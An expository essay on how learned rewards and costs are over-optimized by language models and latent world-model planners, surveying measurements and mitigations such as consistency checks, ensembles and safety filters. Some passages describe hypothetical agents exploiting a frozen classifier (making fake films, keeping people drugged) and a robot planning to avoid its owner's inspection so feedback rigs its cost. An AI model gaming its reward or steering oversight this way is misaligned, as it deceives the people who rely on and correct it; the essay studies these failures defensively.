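The best measurements of how a learned reward fails when it is optimized come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could check the "true" reward of any answer. They used its scores to label the comparisons for training smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote $n$ answers to a question, and they kept the one that the small reward model scored highest. A planner that samples plans and keeps the one with the lowest cost does much the same thing.

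The true reward first rose with $n$ and then fell, following the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The number $d^2$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, picking the best of 100 answers gives a gain of 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and is back to 1.16 with 60,000.

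Independent, normally distributed errors like those in the first example could not produce this fall, because the true value would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that some other mechanism causes the fall. More training data and larger reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance.

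Later work found the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it with the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

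$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

The theory treats the problem as choosing among independent normal draws using comparisons, which is close to the example with 100 plans. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Because of the logarithm, adding data increases the possible gain slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$ but raises the possible gain by only 41%. The logarithm also suggests that $K$, which sets how hard to search, should grow with $\ln M$, because a weaker search wastes some of the data and a stronger one risks making the true result worse. Aouad and colleagues tested this only on language models. The numbers may not hold for a planner, whose candidates come from several rounds of search through a world model with its own errors.

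### More search, worse plans

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports a search failure in latent planners. The adversarial examples in the title are images that researchers optimise until a classifier labels them as cats with high confidence, although a person sees only coloured blocks. A planner similarly optimises actions until the world model predicts that they reach the goal.

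Most studies report only whether the robot eventually succeeds with replanning. Tian and colleagues instead ran a single search on each problem and executed the current plan in the simulator after every iteration. Their main test used the DINO-WM world model on the Wall task, where an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The cross-entropy method (CEM) drew 300 action sequences per iteration and kept the best 30.

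Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30, and to 28% when the search continued for 60 iterations. The predicted cost kept falling even as the success rate dropped. CEM found a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of these.

Another measurement shows the selection effect. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared differences in predicted cost with differences in real cost. On average, 85% of a predicted difference was real at iteration 10, but only 44% was at iteration 20, slightly less than the 50% in the example with 100 plans.

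The test was repeated on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with lower cost. The table gives the share of problems that a planner had solved at some iteration but no longer solved at the end. The last two columns give the success rate of the final plan without replanning, before and after a repair called the round-trip check.

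| World model, task and planner | Solved, then lost | Success, planner alone | Success, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
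| LeWorldModel, Push-T, CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room, CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room, MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Seven of the 13 combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Four of the seven involve Wall, where DINO-WM's failures come from mislabeled training data. In the training images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels record only one. The world model learned both, so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes, and the search found actions that were too large. After the model was fine-tuned on corrected labels, CEM lost only 5% of its solved problems and succeeded in 82%. The labeling mistake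 therefore caused the most dramatic result, but nothing had revealed it beforehand because the model's validation error looked normal.

Obvious ways of spotting the bad plans didn't work well either. On Wall, the predicted cost was about as low for failed plans as for successful ones. Comparing the predicted final state with the training data didn't help, because for all but one of the failed plans the prediction was as close to the data as a real image would be. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall to 52% but slightly lowered it on Cube and Two-Room.

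### The round-trip check

Unlike an image of a fake cat, a plan comes with the actions that are supposed to cause its predicted states, and the repair uses those actions. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on the world model's data to infer the actions between two successive latent states. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the plan is inconsistent with its own prediction.

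These world models predict only one state for every five actions. In a simple room, moving by 1 five times takes the agent to the same place as moving by 5 once and then waiting. The states before and after the five actions therefore determine only the sum of the actions, so the network predicts only the sum. If a plan's five actions add up to 8 but the network predicts 4 from the planned states, the squared mismatch is 16.

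Averaging these mismatches over the plan gives a penalty $r$, and the planner minimises

$$\tilde c = \hat c + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r$$

where $\hat c$ is the ordinary predicted cost. The ratio of standard deviations puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets how much the check counts.

The check raised the success rate of CEM's final plan on Wall from 39% to 76%. Stopping at the best iteration would have given 56%, tripling the number of candidates gave 45%, and penalising plans on which five world models disagreed gave 61%. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. It raised success for all seven planners that had lost many problems, five of them significantly. None of the other six gained significantly, and five of them had a lower success rate with the check, so it is best to run the test first.

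Tian and colleagues used a fixed latent distance as the cost in all 13 combinations. They measured the real cost by applying the same distance to the image the simulator actually reached, so the gap between predicted and real cost comes from the world model. The study therefore shows planners exploiting errors in the world model, not in a learned cost.

The check probably wouldn't catch a plan that exploits an error in the learned cost. The dishwashing robot's learned cost penalises speed, so the robot may plan to wash slowly in dirty water. The world model can predict these movements correctly, in which case the actions match the predicted states and the check's penalty is close to zero, even though the plates come out greasy.

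Other recent studies found similar exploitation of world models. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) report a Push-T example in which CEM found actions with a latent cost of 4.40, compared with 4.75 for an expert's actions, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's. Their own planner also requires the final state, as read by a decoder, to match the goal. It raised average success over four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%, but it also had a new optimiser, a learned starting guess and limits on the actions, so the gain can't be attributed to the decoder check alone.

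*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planning network through a frozen world model. In a cube task, the world model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the gripper had missed it, and better search could not have fixed this error. Retraining the world model on the planner's own attempts, then retraining the planner, raised success on the harder problems from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWorldModel and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another model, PLDM. *CriticJEPA* (2026) relies less on optimisation. It uses the world model mainly to evaluate proposed plans and allows only short corrections to them.

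### Separating the cost from the world model

To find out whether a planner exploits errors in its cost, researchers have to remove the world model's errors. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method similar to Zhang and Li's, scoring 300 plans from each starting point on both their predicted and real outcomes. They compared the two resulting rankings with a physical measure, such as the block's distance from its target.

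For LeWorldModel on Reacher, replacing predicted outcomes with real ones raised the rank correlation from 0.46 to 0.98, so nearly all of the ranking error came from the predictions. On Push-T, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.63, so a good part of the error came from the cost. On Cube, the ranking stayed uninformative even with real outcomes for all five types of world model tested, so the cost itself fails there.

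They also found that the largest part of the prediction error isn't always the part that most harms the choice of plan. A model can misplace the outcomes of all plans by the same amount, or it can get the differences between plans wrong. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error.

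This study also used a latent distance as its cost, but the same design would suit a learned cost. Researchers could score the real outcomes with a cost fitted to demonstrations or comparisons, then increase the amount of search and check whether the true results of the lowest-cost plans start to get worse. A bad ranking at one level of search wouldn't show that the planner exploits the cost's errors. For example, Bai and Xiong's step-counting cost lowered success on Push-T, which shows that the cost was poor but not that more search makes its errors worse.

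Bakshi and Bose came closer to the test we need. Their planner mostly used the true simulator, yet searching harder often made real outcomes worse. The true simulator has no prediction error to exploit, so the learned cost is the likely cause. We still lack the same test in a latent space, where the cost and the world model can both be wrong and a plan may benefit from both errors at once. We can't assume the answer, because MPAIL2's planner got worse late in simulated training even though its learned reward still tracked success.

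### Two networks facing inputs the agent selects

Byrnes objects that LeCun's drives would favour taking control. He makes a separate argument about exploitation of the frozen classifier that he thinks LeCun might use to build the social drives. To train it, people would rate frames of a robot's video from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby feels joy or is in pain, and the network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings.

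Byrnes argues that this agent's frozen classifier and critic both have to generalise correctly. The classifier has to rate scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict intrinsic costs for plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent selects the inputs to both for their low cost, so its search will tend to find whatever errors there are. In one of his examples, the agent finds that films of happy people satisfy the classifier, starts making its own, and discovers that certain textures score even better. In another, it keeps people strapped to beds on heroin, and they thank it repeatedly.

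The evidence supports the idea that a planner can exploit errors in a learned cost. Tian and colleagues' world models were frozen networks with normal validation errors, yet an ordinary search found their weak points within 30 iterations. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall when they optimised against frozen reward models. But the evidence doesn't show that such failures are inevitable. Six of the 13 planners hardly suffered, and correcting one set of labels removed most of the problem on Wall. Those plans only moved an agent, an arm or a block for a few seconds, though, and Byrnes worries about agents that can invent new technology, which have far more unusual plans to choose from.

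Errors in the classifier would also be harder to correct by replanning than errors in the world model. If the world model wrongly predicts that the agent will pass through a wall, the next camera image shows the agent still on the wrong side, and the planner can try again. On Wall, CEM solved 88% of problems with a second plan and shorter searches. If the agent makes a film that the classifier wrongly scores well, the next image is of the film and gets a good score again, so replanning would not correct the mistake.

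The critic can correct its own errors by learning from failures, but it also learns the classifier's mistakes. If it predicts a low cost for a plan that turns out to hurt the robot, the pain sensors record a high cost, and training corrects the prediction. Retraining helped the planner that missed the cube in much the same way, although this works only where the failures are tolerable. But once the classifier has been fooled, the memory contains a low cost for the film, and the critic learns to predict, quite accurately, that making more films will lead to low costs.

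A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives latent states, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the classifier's problem less severe, but he saw no reason it would go away. Using latent states could also make accurate labeling harder. Someone may feel physically well but be distressed, and the latent state may reflect mainly one of these, depending on what the agent is attending to. A person rating the video can't see which one the latent state reflects, so they may label the wrong feeling.

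## Does freezing a learned cost make it as safe as a hardwired one?

A learned cost can't drift once engineers freeze its parameters, as with Byrnes's classifier. In that respect it is as safe as a hardwired cost, though the meaning of either can change if the encoder keeps learning.

Freezing a learned cost also preserves its mistakes, and it matters when the cost is frozen, since MPAIL2's last checkpoint did worse than its best one. A handwritten cost keeps its mistakes too, but an engineer can read the formula and notice that it omits grease. It is much harder to spot that omission in the weights of a neural network. Further feedback can remove such mistakes, but it can also add new ones.

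### When feedback repairs a cost and when it entrenches a mistake

The dishwashing robot's learned cost penalised speed because quickly washed plates tended to be greasy. Suppose the latent state records grease as well as speed, and the cost of a plan is $w_s \times \text{speed} + w_g \times \text{grease}$, with $w_s = 1$ and $w_g = 0$. Washing slowly in dirty water has a speed of 0 and leaves 1 unit of grease. Washing quickly in clean water has a speed of 1 and leaves no grease. The first plan has a cost of 0 and the second has a cost of 1, so the robot washes slowly in dirty water.

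If the owner handles plates from both washes and prefers the clean ones, the learned cost improves. The Bradley-Terry model gave this answer a probability of only 27%, so a gradient step of size 1 moves each weight by 0.73. If the owner only watches a video, in which grease is invisible and slow washing looks more careful, they may prefer the other wash. The model gave that answer a probability of 73%, so each weight would move by 0.27 in the opposite direction.

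| | Weight on speed | Weight on grease | Cost of slow wash, dirty water | Cost of fast wash, clean water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen cost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the owner handles the plates | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| After the owner watches the video | 1.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 1.27 |

Because of the video, grease now lowers the cost, although the owner dislikes it. A second comparison like this one would lower the weight on grease to −0.45.

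The robot's behaviour affects which kind of feedback it gets. If it washes up while the owner is out, the owner may only see videos. This can happen by accident, but a planner that predicts how feedback will change its cost function, and scores its plans with the changed function, would plan to avoid the inspection, because its best plan would cost 0.27 after an inspection and −0.27 after a video.

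In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse agents that learn a reward while optimising it. They show that such an agent may steer its learning towards a particular reward, refuse to learn, or choose an action that is worse than another under every relevant reward. They call a learning process unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to optimise. They call a process uninfluenceable if it only learns facts about the environment, and show that such a process is always unriggable.

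In the example, the owner's opinion of greasy plates is such a fact. A learner with a correct model of the video would know that the owner's answer contains no information about grease. But that model includes assumptions about how people judge, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't get those assumptions from behaviour alone.

A compromise is to collect feedback while the cost stays frozen, retrain it offline, and test the new version before installing it. The robot's behaviour would still affect which situations people judge, but they would have a chance to catch a negative weight on grease before the robot acted on it. We don't yet have experiments with latent planners that show how often continued feedback repairs a cost and how often it makes the cost worse.

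### Treating the cost as evidence

A robot can also keep its cost fixed and trust it less in unfamiliar situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes the designer had certain training environments in mind and probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there.

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, and let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals of the behaviour they produce in the training environment. The probability that the designer really wanted the weights $w$ is then

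$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the written reward and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, and each of them requires solving a planning problem. A cheaper approximation pretends that the designer gave $\beta$ demonstrations with feature totals $\tilde\phi$ and applies energy-based inverse reinforcement learning to them.

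Suppose a designer assigns a cost of 1 to each square of dirt and 2 to each square of grass. The training map contains no lava, so the designer forgets about it and leaves its cost at 0. That map can't show whether lava should cost 0, 1 or 10, so suppose the robot considers all three equally likely. It can now take a short route over two squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over six squares of dirt.

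| Cost of lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as written | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Average of the three | 5.67 | 6 |

A robot that minimises the average cost still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore minimise the worst-case cost, which is 12 for the short route and 6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point for comparing costs across candidate cost functions. Suppose one candidate gives plans A and B costs of 1 and 3, and another gives them 5 and 4. The worst cases are 5 and 4, so the planner chooses B. If we subtract 4 from both costs under the second candidate, B still costs less than A under that candidate, but the worst cases become 1 and 3, so the planner chooses A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average behaviour in the training environment worked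 best.

The method was tested in a small grid world where 5% of the test map was lava. In one version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each square, and its reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. That reward was a frozen learned cost, and the robot still largely avoided the lava. The robot performed much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the planner received that label instead of the unusual observation.

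The method plans for the worst case, so it also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold on the unfamiliar square. It also needs the true reward to be close to one of the candidates, and the experiments used only linear rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of rewards for which Bayesian inference is feasible, but this inference is difficult over the weights of a large neural network.

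### Several costs instead of one

A cheaper way to represent uncertainty is an ensemble, in which engineers train several cost networks with different starting weights or samples of the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious ways of combining their scores. In terms of costs, they are

$$C_{worst} = \max_k C_k, \qquad C_{var} = \text{mean}(C_k) + \lambda\,\text{Var}(C_k)$$

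Suppose three networks score an ordinary plan and a strange one, and $\lambda$ is 1:

| Plan | Three costs | Mean | Worst | Mean plus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.01 |
| Strange | 0.5, 1.0, 6.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8.67 |

The mean favours the strange plan, but both cautious scores favour the ordinary one.

The evidence comes mainly from language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that earlier experiments showed cautious scoring can greatly reduce the damage from optimising a learned reward, particularly when some of the labels are wrong. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in the final training. Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors, and a cautious score can't detect an error that every member makes.

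A latent planner's costs would usually share one encoder, so they probably resemble the less varied ensembles. If quickly washed plates are always greasy in the training data, all the networks may learn to penalise speed. They will then all assign a low cost to washing slowly in dirty water.

Another method penalises unfamiliar options directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) bases its penalty on random network distillation, which CDRED used to measure familiarity. It applies the penalty when choosing the best of $N$ answers from a language model, much as a planner chooses the candidate with the lowest cost. The paper proves that this beats choosing by score alone, but only in a simplified model that it doesn't claim is realistic.

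*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much caution makes good behaviour look bad, so the agent never chooses it. The strange plan in the table may have a true cost of 1, but the planner would still reject it under both cautious scores.

### Keeping the search near familiar behaviour

A designer can also restrict the plans that the planner considers. One way is to estimate the probability $p(\tau)$ of each plan in the recorded data and minimise

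$$C(\tau) - \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

so that rare plans carry a penalty. Suppose an ordinary plan has a probability of 1 in 2, a recovery after a slip 1 in 1,000, and a strange plan 1 in a million. With $\lambda = 1$, their penalties are 0.7, 6.9 and 13.8. If the learned cost is 20 too low for the strange plan, this penalty may not be enough to stop the planner from choosing it. Doubling $\lambda$ raises the strange plan's disadvantage over the ordinary one to 26.2, which is enough if their true costs are equal. But a recovery must then look 12.4 cheaper than an ordinary plan before the robot will attempt it.

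Planners measure familiarity in various ways. As Tian and colleagues recount, Boney and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from recorded sequences of states and actions, and used it to keep plans close to the data. Boney's group had found a case where the true reward fell as planning continued while the predicted reward stayed high. *PLUME* (2026), a system for multi-fingered robot hands, draws its candidate plans from a probabilistic model learned from data. It doesn't rank them by predicted reward alone, because that can favour plans that exploit errors in the world model.

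A designer can also have the planner try fewer plans, so that it is less likely to encounter a rare, large error in the cost. The learned planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* used 9 simulated plans per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest competing method, and performed at least as well as existing planners. This doesn't show that the smaller search was safer, because the 9 plans are successive improvements rather than random draws, and a planner trained to minimise a faulty cost may learn to produce plans whose cost is wrongly low.

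Staying close to demonstrations also doesn't help when the demonstrations contain the mistake. If every demonstrator drags the block across the hot plate, that route gets almost no penalty for straying from the demonstrations. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the world model on the plans that the search produces, rather than keeping those plans close to the demonstrations. This makes a wider range of predictions reliable but doesn't change the learned cost.

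Caution during the first round of training may even cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines language models that were first trained to stay near a reference behaviour and then allowed to adapt online. Greater caution in the first stage amplified reward hacking in the second. The result may not carry over to planners, but it is a reason to retest a cautious system if its designers let it resume learning.

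### Adding constraints that the learned cost can't outweigh

In the earlier pushing example, a learned cost with larger weights outweighed the heat term. A constraint avoids this by rejecting any plan that leaves the object on the hot plate, however low its learned cost. Designers can write the constraint by hand or learn it separately from the task.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn one for failures such as spills, which are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. People label images as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns a number $\ell(z)$ that is negative for latent states in which the failure has happened. A second network then learns a safety value inside the frozen world model:

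$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. A negative value means that the robot will fail even if it does its best from now on.

Suppose a robot sharply lifts an open bag of sweets. Nothing has spilled yet, so $\ell$ is 0.6, but even the best next action leads to a value of −0.2, so $V$, the minimum of the two, is −0.2. After a gentle lift, $\ell$ is 0.7 and the best next value is 0.5, so $V$ is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter allows the gentle lift and replaces the sharp one with the action it predicts to be safest. Finishing the task sooner can't make up for a spill, as it could in an ordinary sum of costs, because $V$ is a minimum over time.

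In a simulated task where a robot had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%. On a real arm, a deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and only one sweet fell out in three of those four spills. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of new colours. It failed with some bags of M&Ms, which were stiffer, probably because the world model mispredicted how they would move.

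Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, address such mispredictions by treating uncertain predictions as failures too. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects. On another block task with 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

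| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| With a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The cruder measure, which doesn't separate ignorance from ordinary randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left many more tasks unfinished. The study's statistical guarantee limits how often the method flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but it doesn't limit how often the robot fails.

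Conformal calibration can limit the chance of missing a hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use a classifier that gives dangerous actions high scores. They set the threshold at the 11th lowest score among 598 known hazards. If a new hazard comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 possible ranks. The chance that it falls below the threshold and is missed is therefore 11 in 599, or about 1.8%.

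Three filters were tested in a maze where a ball had to avoid a block. The first used the planner's own latent state, the second used a latent state trained for both prediction and safety, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

| Latent state used by the filter | All hazards accepted | Hazards from the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
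| Planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Trained for both | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three roughly met the 2% target, but the first filter missed 15% of the hazards that the block caused. The block was visible in the images, but the planner's encoder had discarded it. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and collisions fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. The test covered only one maze and one world model, but it suggests that a safety constraint may need its own encoder.

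The guarantee holds only if the encoder and classifier are fixed before calibration and don't change afterward. It also covers only hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions, and a planner may propose very different actions. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead keeps adjusting its threshold during operation. Its guarantee limits only the average rate over time of actions rated unsafe by the learned safety value, so a robot could meet a 1% limit even if all its unsafe actions happened during the few minutes when a child was in the room.

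### Which constraints can engineers write by hand?

Limits on force, temperature and battery charge are easy to write because sensors measure these quantities, but a planner also has to predict them, and some are much harder to predict than others.

| Term | Present value | Future value | Guarantee that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | Meter | Simple formula | As good as the estimate of power use |
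| Force | Force sensor | World model, for contact that hasn't happened yet | A hardwired switch can stop the motors after the limit, but can't prevent the contact |
| Temperature | Thermometer or infrared camera | Usually a world model | A switch can react to a reading, but something hot may keep heating |
| A person in pain | Learned classifier | World model and learned classifier | At most a statistical limit, relative to people's labels |

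Battery charge is the easiest case. If the robot uses 1% of its charge per minute and is 8 minutes from the charger, a rule with a 4% margin sends it back when its charge falls to 12%. The rule needs no latent state, and an engineer can check it by hand.

Even a fixed temperature limit can depend on learned perception. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a limit of 72°C. A safety filter that used only a colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera lifted it every time. Both filters had the same limit, but colour images contain little information about temperature.

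They then trained a third world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, and gave the robot only the ordinary camera during the test. The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often much earlier than necessary. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, though it still couldn't tell how hot the wax was.

A failure can also be easy to detect but hard to predict. In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. After conformal calibration, filters with and without a touch sensor both allowed 14% of the pours that would spill rice, close to the target of 12%. But the filter with touch allowed 60% of the harmless pours from an empty bottle, while the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter safer mainly by making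 it block most pours, including harmless ones.

Pain has both problems, and no sensor can provide the correct labels for calibration. Engineers could freeze a pain classifier and set its threshold so that the filter misses only 2% of labelled cases. But if the raters recognise only half of the people who are in pain, the other half won't be labelled as hazards in the calibration data. The filter could miss all of that half and 2% of the labelled half, which is 51% of all cases, while still meeting its 2% limit.
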